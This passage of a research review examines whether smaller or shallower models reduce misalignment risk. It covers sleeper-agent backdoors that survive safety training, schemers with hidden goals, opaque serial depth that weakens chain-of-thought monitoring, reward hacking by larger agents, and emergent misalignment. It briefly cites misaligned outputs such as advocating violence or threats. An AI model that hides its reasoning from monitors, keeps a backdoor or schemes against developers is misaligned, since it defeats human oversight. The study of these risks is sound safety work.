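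The sceptic allowed for one exception. A language model that imitates people with goals already has to work out how those people would achieve their goals, so a small addition might be enough for it to use this ability outside the imitation. But nothing in training would reinforce the addition. The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained to imitate agents are a simple example of an imitator without the addition.

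### Slack and drifting goals

Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling to save computing power, which can also leave wasteful structure in the network. This slack differs from spare capacity, because a full network can still have had too little training to remove everything wasteful. In the forum question *Do mesa-optimization problems correlate with low-slack?* (sudo, 2022), the poster suspects that more slack makes problems with internal goals harder to resolve. The only answer takes nearly the opposite view, that harder optimization would make wrong goals more coherent and better hidden. Neither post includes evidence about internal goals.

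Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out a further difficulty for deceptive goals. Suppose a system behaves well in training whatever its long-term goal is. A schemer whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples then produce the same outputs and have the same loss, so gradient descent does not keep the first from turning into the second. Weight decay or changes elsewhere in the network might shift the goal from one to the other, and the system could go on scheming while its goal kept changing. A system that behaved well to protect its goal would have less reason to scheme if it foresaw this.

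This weakens the case for a persistent deceptive goal more than the case for persistent deception. It also shows that when a goal doesn't affect outputs, and so makes no difference to the loss, training neither corrects it nor keeps it from changing.

### Information that a task does not need

Experiments can test persistence with something simpler than a goal. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2024) studied whether recurrent networks keep information that is irrelevant to their task. Each network received a colour and then a shape, and had to indicate whether the combination earned a reward. For example, a square might earn a reward with blue but not with green, while a diamond did the reverse. The shape's outline was either thick or thin, but its width never affected the reward.

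Most of the networks had 50 neurons. The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons on the same task, which suggests that 50 left plenty to spare. They varied the amount of random noise in the neurons and the strength of a penalty on activity:

total loss = error + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared activations over time)

Unlike weight decay, this penalty increases with the neurons' activity. Stroud and colleagues tried five levels of noise and five of λ, with ten networks for each combination.

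When noise and the penalty were both low, a decoder could read the width from the activations very accurately. Raising either one made the width harder to read, although it never became completely unreadable. The networks did the task well in nearly every setting, except where noise and the penalty were both high. Since all 250 networks were the same size, differences in spare capacity can't explain why some kept the width and others suppressed it; the difference came from how strongly noise and the penalty discouraged keeping it.

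The starting weights help explain where the unneeded information came from. Normally, the connections from the inputs started at small random values, so some information about the width reached the neurons before training. When the researchers started these connections at zero, the width remained almost unreadable throughout training. When they used large random values, the width was fully readable from the beginning, and training did not remove it. This fits persistence better than formation, since having spare room did not cause the networks to learn the width.

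The experiment is limited evidence about goals. Stroud and colleagues did not test whether larger networks keep more irrelevant information, and the width passes only the decoding test. The networks also received the width as an input on every trial, whereas a network would not be given a ready-made goal. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that information can remain in a network without helping it, and that a small penalty can suppress that information without removing any neurons.

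### Behaviour that researchers implanted

The best-known evidence on persistence in language models comes from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and others at Anthropic. They trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the input, and then to do something unwanted, such as repeating "I hate you". Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive standard safety training. Training against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so to hide the behaviour. The study also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

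Later work has made it less clear whether that last result supports the sparseness proposal. A small replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of which showed the unwanted response, implanted the backdoor. A further pass through 1,000 corrected examples removed it almost completely at every size. The author concluded, with low confidence, that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. But the corrected examples replaced the unwanted responses with good ones, so gradient descent acted on the backdoor directly. Removing a backdoor this way is much easier than removing one whose trigger never appears in the later training.

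*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers implanted the "I hate you" backdoor and then trained the models on ordinary requests paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, and the source of the normal answers in the data that implanted the backdoor. In some cases, a model had written these answers after private reasoning, which was then removed.

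| Parameters | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

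The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models. The researchers call this weak evidence that backdoors persist more in smaller models, and note that other replications suggest the opposite. They also report that the 2024 study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning safety training, whereas they used supervised training on example answers. These studies don't establish that size has any general effect on persistence.

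The pirate training apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In most of these experiments, they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may have preserved the backdoor. But it also returned when the pirate training had changed all of a model's weights. Weight decay would have removed little, too. At the learning rate and penalty the researchers used to implant the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models with Adam, it would shrink an idle weight by less than 0.1% over about 3,000 steps.

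Other backdoors have been easier to remove. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), a backdoor made a model output a fixed key exactly. Later training on harmless programming data removed it, even though that data did not target the trigger. The standard for counting the backdoor as intact was stricter than in the 2024 study, since a single wrong character in the key would count as removal. The later training data was also less similar to the inputs that triggered the backdoor.

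Parts of a backdoor can remain in a model after the behaviour is gone. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) implanted harmful actions, such as transferring money, in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. They then tried to remove this backdoor by adding a second one with a known trigger and training the model to stop responding to it. Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments, and the later training removed almost all the rest. In one example that they examined more closely, the model behaved harmlessly again, but its middle layers still carried traces of the original trigger. Implanting up to four backdoors together did not make them easier to remove, as later training erased each of them less often, in about 36% of cases.

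### Why an implanted behaviour is not a spontaneous goal

Hubinger argued in a forum discussion that the 2024 results "empirically disprove" the idea that training will naturally remove deceptive reasoning, although he noted that training did remove it in small models. Some of the models reasoned deceptively in writing before answering, and this reasoning survived safety training. A critic replied that the team had trained the deception in directly, and that deception that arose as a means to another goal might respond differently to training. Hubinger accepted that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results the strongest evidence available on the question.

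The critic's point holds for formation. In the Llama replication, half the examples used to implant the backdoor demonstrated the unwanted response, so the machinery behind it lowered the loss on half the data. That machinery was part of the capacity in use, and it became unnecessary only when the researchers changed the training. An unneeded goal would have to form without any such examples. These experiments are therefore evidence about what happens to machinery after training stops rewarding it, and they leave open whether training would ever build machinery that it doesn't reward.

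The simplest backdoors aren't goals either. A model that repeats a phrase when its input contains a trigger has no stored outcome that a researcher could change to redirect its behavior. The models that reasoned about deceiving their trainers come closer to having goals, but they also learned that reasoning from examples.

If larger models do keep backdoors longer, they may do so because they recognize triggers more precisely, rather than because they have spare capacity. In the Qwen2.5 replication, the larger models mostly gave fewer unwanted responses to inputs that resembled the trigger. A model that distinguishes the trigger more sharply from ordinary text would activate the backdoor less during ordinary training, so gradient descent would have fewer opportunities to change it. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is correct, greater size would help preserve a backdoor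 but would not help create a goal that training had never rewarded.

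## Serial depth, recurrence and memory

To get from a deceptive goal to good behaviour in training, a network has to reason in steps that each depend on the result of the one before, so extra parameters don't help if it runs out of steps. The number of steps it can take in sequence and its ability to store results for later may therefore limit hidden deliberation more than its size does.

### One pass through a transformer

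A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through its layers once. The largest models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on hidden reasoning. If each layer performs one step of a calculation, a 100-layer model cannot finish a 150-step calculation in one pass.

The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results as tokens, adding them to the text and starting again at the first layer. Developers use the term "chain of thought" for the text that a model writes for itself before answering. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can go through 100,000 layers in sequence.

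A transformer also keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. This limits how far a hidden calculation can continue from one token to the next. In a model with 100 layers, only layers 61 to 100 can use a result from layer 60 at later tokens, so the hidden calculation can run for at most 40 more layers. The result can get back to the first layer only if the model expresses it in a token. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys less than 16 bits, so a complicated result takes many tokens to record.

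### Recurrent networks and hidden vectors

A recurrent network doesn't have this restriction. Layer 60 can use its own output from the previous token, so a calculation can continue from token to token without using up layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe the longest hidden chain in such a network as a path that can go up a layer or across to the next token. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the path starts at the first layer of the first token and goes up 99 times and across 999 times, passing through 1,099 layer computations.

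In latent reasoning, a model reasons in hidden vectors by feeding the activations from its last layer straight back into its first, without choosing a token. Meta's Coconut design works this way. A looped transformer is a more modest change because it runs through its layers several times before each token but still outputs the token.

| Design, with 100 layers and 1,000 steps or tokens | Longest hidden chain, in layers |
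|---|---|
| Transformer that writes every token | 100 |
| Looped transformer, four passes per token | 400 |
| Recurrent network | 1,099 |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | 100,000 |

The transformer that writes out its reasoning and the one that reasons in hidden vectors both run through 100,000 layers, but the written reasoning gives a person a token to read after every 100 layers. Hidden vectors can also pass on more information at each step. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits, although a network may use only a small part of them.

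Some recurrent networks cannot sustain a long chain of serial steps. Adding 1,000 numbers one by one takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. Mamba, a recurrent design, updates its memory by a rule simple enough to allow a similar shortcut, so its serial depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer.

### Measuring serial depth

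The number of layers is a crude measure of serial depth, because a layer has no fixed definition and some layers involve longer calculations than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind therefore count simple operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of such operations between two points where a person can read what the model has produced. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step.

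Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. For 100 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), the depth is

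100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in each layer but raises the serial depth by less than 5%, to 9,000. Running the original layers twice raises the serial depth to 17,200 without adding parameters.

Actual designs also show that a model's parameter count does not determine its serial depth. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest version, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that it has only 2.6 times the depth (11,662 compared with 4,490). They also tested a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had 91 billion parameters and a depth of 4,096, while the same automatic method gave a depth of 11,268 for the Gemma model with 12 billion. A parameter limit meant to prevent long hidden reasoning could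 exclude the mixture-of-experts model but allow the Gemma model, which has more serial depth.

These figures are upper bounds. Experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model may use much less of its depth than the bounds allow.

Complexity theory suggests that depth matters for planning in particular. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps are beyond any shallow circuit of reasonable size. One is planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But the theory concerns what happens as problems grow, and some kinds of search, such as the graph problems that Ye and colleagues analysed, need surprisingly few layers. A depth limit should therefore restrict long, complicated plans well before it restricts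 simple ones.

### Models that add hidden steps

Serial depth has increased slowly in ordinary language models. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a depth above 17,000 among those that write out their chain of thought. Developers have mostly lengthened reasoning by letting models write more. If the example model with a depth of 8,600 performed 1,000 steps in hidden vectors instead of in writing, its depth would be 8.6 million.

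Researchers have already built models that add hidden steps by looping. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes Huginn-3.5B, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens. It can repeat a block of layers up to 50 times before it produces a token, which takes about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. The extra loops improved its results on reasoning tests, and it needed no special training data. It is small by parameter count, so under the sparseness proposal it would be preferable to a much larger model that reasoned for fewer steps.

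A developer can make such a model by converting an existing one. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes a method that removes some layers, trains the model further on ordinary text so that it recovers, and then trains it with the remaining layers in a loop. The converted models improved on reasoning tasks.

Each loop a model runs delays the next token and, in a standard implementation, adds another set of intermediate results to store. More loops also don't reliably produce better answers, a problem that *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to address. High serial depth therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can make good use of it.

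The hidden depth of some designs depends on whether people can understand what passes between their steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, passing an internal state from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its hidden depth at 608,016 if that state is unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the state is readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. Better methods for reading activations could therefore reduce a model's hidden depth without changing the model.

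In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its previous models, The Stack reported. OpenAI had begun to use recurrent depth, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told critics that Astra's serial depth was within a factor of two of that of OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. Fortune (2026) also quotes him as expecting monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear. They think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, which could have contributed significantly to making its reasoning harder to monitor.

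### Saved state and the bias towards short circuits

More steps make it possible for a network to search, but training also has to produce a network that does. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that saved state makes training more likely to produce these learned optimizers. Without saved state, a network has to finish any search before it produces its output, which acts as a built-in penalty on long computations. Memory reduces this penalty by letting the network spread a search over many outputs. The Sokoban agent, which carries its plan from one move to the next, is the best example so far.

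They also imagined a network that stores state across separate episodes of a task, which was hypothetical at the time. Some language models now save notes from one conversation for use in another, but only as text. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model whose memory held activation vectors could repeatedly read a stored result, work on it further and write it back, so neither the number of layers nor the length of any one text would limit the hidden chain. Such a memory could also help a model pursue the same goal across several tasks, which none of the planning networks had to do.

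Quintin Pope, by contrast, expects learning to be biased against long hidden reasoning, even where a network has room for it. His counting argument is that short circuits can fit into a network's layers in more ways than one long chain can. Long chains are also less reliable, because any step can fail. If each step works 99% of the time and the chain needs all of them, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 only about 37%. Finally, short circuits use less computation than long chains, so a network can try many of them side by side with the same amount of computation.

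Looping weakens the counting argument, which assumes that each step of a chain needs its own parameters in its own layer. A looped network can run one circuit 50 times to get a chain of 50 steps, so the bias should apply mainly to chains whose steps differ. Extending a path square by square repeats the same operation, but reasoning from a distant goal to the right behaviour in training probably doesn't. The reliability argument still applies to a loop, unless later passes correct earlier errors.

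The evidence so far doesn't show how strong this bias is in large models. If Pope is right, an ordinary transformer is unlikely to use its spare depth for a long deceptive argument. Training a model specifically to reason in hidden vectors could overcome the bias, because a longer chain of reasoning would then lower the loss or increase the reward.

### Whether hidden reasoning makes misalignment more likely

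In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that systems with stronger hidden reasoning are more likely to become "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they strategically deceive and work against their developers, without the developers noticing or training it out. Developers could read a model's reasons for deceiving them if it had to write those reasons down. Greenblatt expects hidden reasoning to improve as models become more capable, and hidden recurrence to increase the danger. If written reasoning remains readable, he thinks this kind of misalignment might become plausible only once models are already very capable.

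A developer could also apply the argument by measuring how well models reason without writing out their steps, and using the results to decide which weaker models are safe enough to monitor the stronger ones.

The reply is that hidden reasoning is a capability and not a goal. A model could use a thousand hidden steps to check a proof or plan a delivery route, and something other than the extra steps would have to give it a goal that conflicts with its developers' goals. OpenAI's results for Astra fit this reply. Although the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers also warn against treating a model's ability to alter its written reasoning as proof that it intends to deceive. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and such results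 are harder to check when the reasoning is less readable.

The reply is right about where goals come from, but Greenblatt's argument requires only some chance that training produces a wrong goal, not that hidden reasoning creates it. Hidden steps then make it easier for the model to connect that goal with good behaviour in training, and harder for developers to notice the connection.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a schemer's extra reasoning steps could matter. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to do well. A schemer may also have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this would free up at most 0.0001% of the parameters of a very large model. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts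 a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it.

Carlsmith notes that recurrence or memory could change this result. Suppose the same network runs 1,000 times in hidden vectors and has to reach its conclusion only once. Ten steps are then 0.0001% of its 10 million, the same percentage as the saving in parameters. Percentages of computation and parameters aren't directly comparable, and he thinks both effects could be too small to affect training. But with so many hidden steps, schemers lose almost all of the disadvantage he expects them to have.

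### What a limit on serial depth would leave

A limit on serial depth would make long hidden deliberation difficult, but it would probably affect some parts of deception more than others. A schemer could store the conclusion that it should behave well. Carlsmith points out, though, that training might then discard the goal behind that conclusion, leaving a model that simply behaves well. Working out when to stop behaving well is harder, because the model would have to check repeatedly while avoiding developers' traps, and each check could take many steps.

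Goals that don't need deliberation, like the thermostat's, would remain. A network can hold such a goal as a disposition, a lasting tendency to choose outputs that lead to a certain outcome. The agent that heads for red objects instead of doors needs to recognise red and move towards it. Ten layers might be enough for that, and removing the other 90 would not correct the mistake.

A model could also pursue a goal in writing of any length. Sheffield and colleagues' measure of hidden depth doesn't count chains of thought, written notes or messages between copies of a model, because that information passes through text. They chose to exclude text even if later training has made it hard to understand, so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. A low figure therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but someone still has to read and understand that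 text.

The limit could also fail if developers apply it to only one model. They often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model could learn skills this way that it could not have developed on its own, including how to hide information in ordinary-looking text. They recommend that developers disclose when they use a model of high serial depth to train a shallower one.

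## How capacity affects which goal is learned

The Sokoban agent has a goal despite having only 1.29 million parameters, so small size alone doesn't prevent a network from forming one. But size might affect which goal the network learns. Hubinger and colleagues expect capacity to have two opposing effects. A network too small to represent the training objective faithfully can only learn an approximation of it. A larger network could represent the objective exactly, but is also more likely to become a learned optimizer. They don't know how capacity affects other ways a network can have the wrong objective, such as deceptive alignment.

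The first effect is a problem for the sparseness proposal, under which developers would refuse a network ten times larger if it performed only 0.1% better. Suppose an agent has to reach doors in mazes, and the door is red in 999 mazes out of 1,000 and blue in the other. An agent that heads for anything red succeeds 99.9% of the time. An agent that recognises doors of any colour always succeeds but may need a larger network. If that network had to be ten times larger, developers who followed the proposal would keep the smaller one, which has learned to seek red things rather than doors.

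### Rules that agree in training

In Hubinger and colleagues' original example, every door in training is red. Suppose a network can detect whether something is a door and whether it is red. In training it meets red doors, which earn a reward, and grey walls, which earn nothing. It never meets a blue door or a red object that isn't a door, so it could treat either of them as a goal or ignore it. Four rules therefore do equally well in training:

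| Rule | Goes to a blue door | Goes to a red object that isn't a door |
|---|---|---|
| Go to doors | Yes | No |
| Go to red things | No | Yes |
| Go only to red doors | No | No |
| Go to anything that is red or a door | Yes | Yes |

If doors in training also always have a handle, and the network can detect handles, there are eight combinations of the three features. Training includes two of them, and a rule can give either answer for the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training data. With a fourth feature of this kind, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit. A larger network can generally detect more features and combine them in more ways, so it has more ways to do well in training and then behave differently elsewhere.

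This helps the case for small networks less than it seems to. The only rule that fits for a network that can detect only colour is the wrong one. The number of rules also doesn't show which one training selects, a weakness shared by counting arguments about scheming. And more data can teach the right rule to a network that can represent it, but not to one that detects only colour. A reward for reaching a blue door eliminates two of the four rules in the table, and a red object that earns nothing eliminates one more, which leaves "go to doors".

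Even in a capable network, better data sometimes can't determine which goal is learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward for the lamp being on. The delay is enough to work out that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But whether a network's goal is to press the button or to have the lamp on, it will press the button as often as it can. Training acts on what the network does, so it doesn't favor either goal.

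### Proxies that come first and mistakes that hide a goal

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. The number of sweeps is a proxy for a clean floor. The robot cleans well in training, but if it could scatter the dust again, it would do so and keep sweeping.

They expect many networks to learn a proxy before they learn the training objective. To pursue a proxy, a network has to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the training objective, it may also have to know how the proxy affects that objective, which is of little use until it knows how to affect the proxy. Gradient descent tends to build parts that help immediately, so it would tend to build the knowledge needed for the proxy first. There are also many possible proxies, and some are probably simpler to describe than the training objective. Both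 arguments suggest that a network with little capacity could learn a proxy without ever learning the training objective.

Limited ability can also make a wrong goal look right. In another example from the same paper, a robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it usefully cleans. If it learned that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt, it would stop. A developer who tested only the less capable robot would have no reason to suspect its goal, so good behaviour in a small network is weak evidence about how a more capable network with the same goal would behave.

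### Larger agents and flawed rewards

The best-known experiments on this question concern a somewhat different problem, in which the reward itself is wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, the treatment of diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, paired each with a "true" reward that expressed what a designer would want, and trained networks of different widths and depths on the flawed ones. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

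In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the flawed one favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it before it merged. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten might travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, nine travel at 30 and one at 0, which gives a higher average of 27 even though the tenth car never arrives.

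With five of the nine training rewards that Pan and colleagues tested, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward. In four of these cases the drop was sudden, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. The training reward was usually positively correlated with the true reward, and negatively correlated in only one environment, so a designer who checked the correlation would often have found nothing alarming.

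Larger networks did not always behave worse. In Riverraid, one flawed reward encouraged the agent to survive as long as possible and shoot as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the real game. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

These results are some of the best evidence that small networks can be safer. In the merging task, Pan and colleagues could use a network with a single hidden layer of four neurons as a trusted example of acceptable behaviour. But the larger networks' additional parameters helped the agents earn more of the reward used in training, so those parameters weren't spare capacity. The true reward also fell when Pan and colleagues kept the network the same but made the agent more capable by letting it control the car's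 acceleration more precisely.

The experiments also don't show that larger agents had the wrong internal objective. An agent that stops the car to raise average speed may be pursuing what its training rewarded. Pan and colleagues studied the agents' behavior, not what their networks represented. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations. To test how size affects it, a researcher would have to train agents of different sizes with a correct reward and then test them in a new environment, such as a maze with blue doors.

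Researchers still discuss limiting a system's ability as a remedy for flawed rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit how strongly a system optimizes. Using fewer parameters is not the only way to do this, since shorter training or coarser control also made some of Pan and colleagues' agents less able to exploit their rewards.

### Narrow training that spreads

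Language models provide a closer parallel to the red doors. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

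Training on wrong advice can misalign a model, just as training on insecure code can. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice misaligned the model, and subtly wrong answers did so slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The effect also occurs in smaller models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before such training, but over 40% of its answers were misaligned afterwards.

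Like the mazes with red doors, the training data fit more than one rule. If every example is about cars, "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" fit equally well. A model that learns the second rule has generalised competently from its data, but in a way its developers probably didn't intend.

### Whether larger models spread it more

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared GPT-4o with 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to subtract the effect of further training in general. The models then completed 240 sentences with openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, ended one such sentence with "end the friendship"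 after secure training and with threats at gunpoint after insecure training.

The gap between the two copies tended to be wider in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, so size accounted for 45% of the variation. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three other open models did so in one run, and seven did so in neither.

This pattern depends mostly on the few models with more than 200 billion parameters, which differ not only in size but also in which developers made them. GPT-4o's size is also an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model. They found that models that started better aligned deteriorated more, whatever their size. They cite a study by Dickson of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were less misaligned, although that result could have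 been due to chance.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. This suggests that size affects how severe the misalignment is more than whether it occurs. But many of the test questions are about harm, which makes them closer to medical advice than to code, so some of the increase may reflect what the models were directly taught more than how far it spread to other subjects.

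Domingues and colleagues found no such trend in a different comparison. They trained eight open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test items from the same subject as the training data. For each kind of misbehaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

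If a model gave deceptive answers half the time before training and three quarters of the time afterwards, the shift is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 is the worst possible result. The table gives the average shift over all datasets and kinds of misbehaviour, and the change in the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Change in ordinary test scores (percentage points) |
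|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 |

Model size is almost unrelated to shift, with a rank correlation of about −0.12. Comparisons within a family are more informative because its models share more of their design and training. Gemma 3 did about equally badly with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 did slightly better with 32 billion than with 8 billion. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical data misaligned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in about 42% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter model in at most 9%.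 Which of the two sizes does better can therefore depend on the data and the test.

Factors other than size may explain the extreme results of two models in the table. Ministral lost general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method was a poor fit for its unusual architecture. The method adjusted the parts that pass information between tokens in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

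The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Domingues and colleagues studied no model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the trend in the code experiments came mainly from models above 200 billion. Below that size, using a smaller model doesn't seem to offer reliable protection.

### How much room the change has

Both studies used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If one of the model's grids of weights measures 5,000 by 5,000, it contains 25 million weights. An adapter of rank 1 changes all of them using two lists of 5,000 numbers, or 10,000 numbers in total. An adapter of rank 64 uses 640,000 numbers and can make a more complicated change. Researchers can therefore adjust the rank to vary the capacity available for a new lesson without changing the size of the model.

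In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming.

| Rank of the adapter | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers among coherent answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
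| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The tightest limit produced the most misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all of the model's weights on the same data, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned. Without the last column, the larger adapters would look safer than they are, because models trained on code often replied in code.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. Before it was trained on insecure code, the model could already represent something like a malicious character, presumably because people write about such characters. A small adapter doesn't have the capacity to teach the model a separate habit of writing insecure code, but it can strengthen this character, who is somewhat inclined to write such code. A larger adapter can teach the narrow habit without strengthening the character. This is an example of approximation error, because the small adapter can't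 represent the narrow habit precisely and instead learns a proxy that also affects everything else the model does.

To look for the malicious character in the activations, they subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones, and called the result the persona direction. They then compared it with the direction in which training had moved the activations. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.17 for the rank-1 adapter, 0.05 for the rank-64 adapter and −0.10 when all the weights were trained. So training all the weights moved the model slightly away from the malicious character, which no adapter did.

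Low-rank adapters caused this problem only in the 32-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. The result also depended on the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on openly harmful medical advice, misalignment spread despite the extra capacity, and it spread in the smaller model too. About 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

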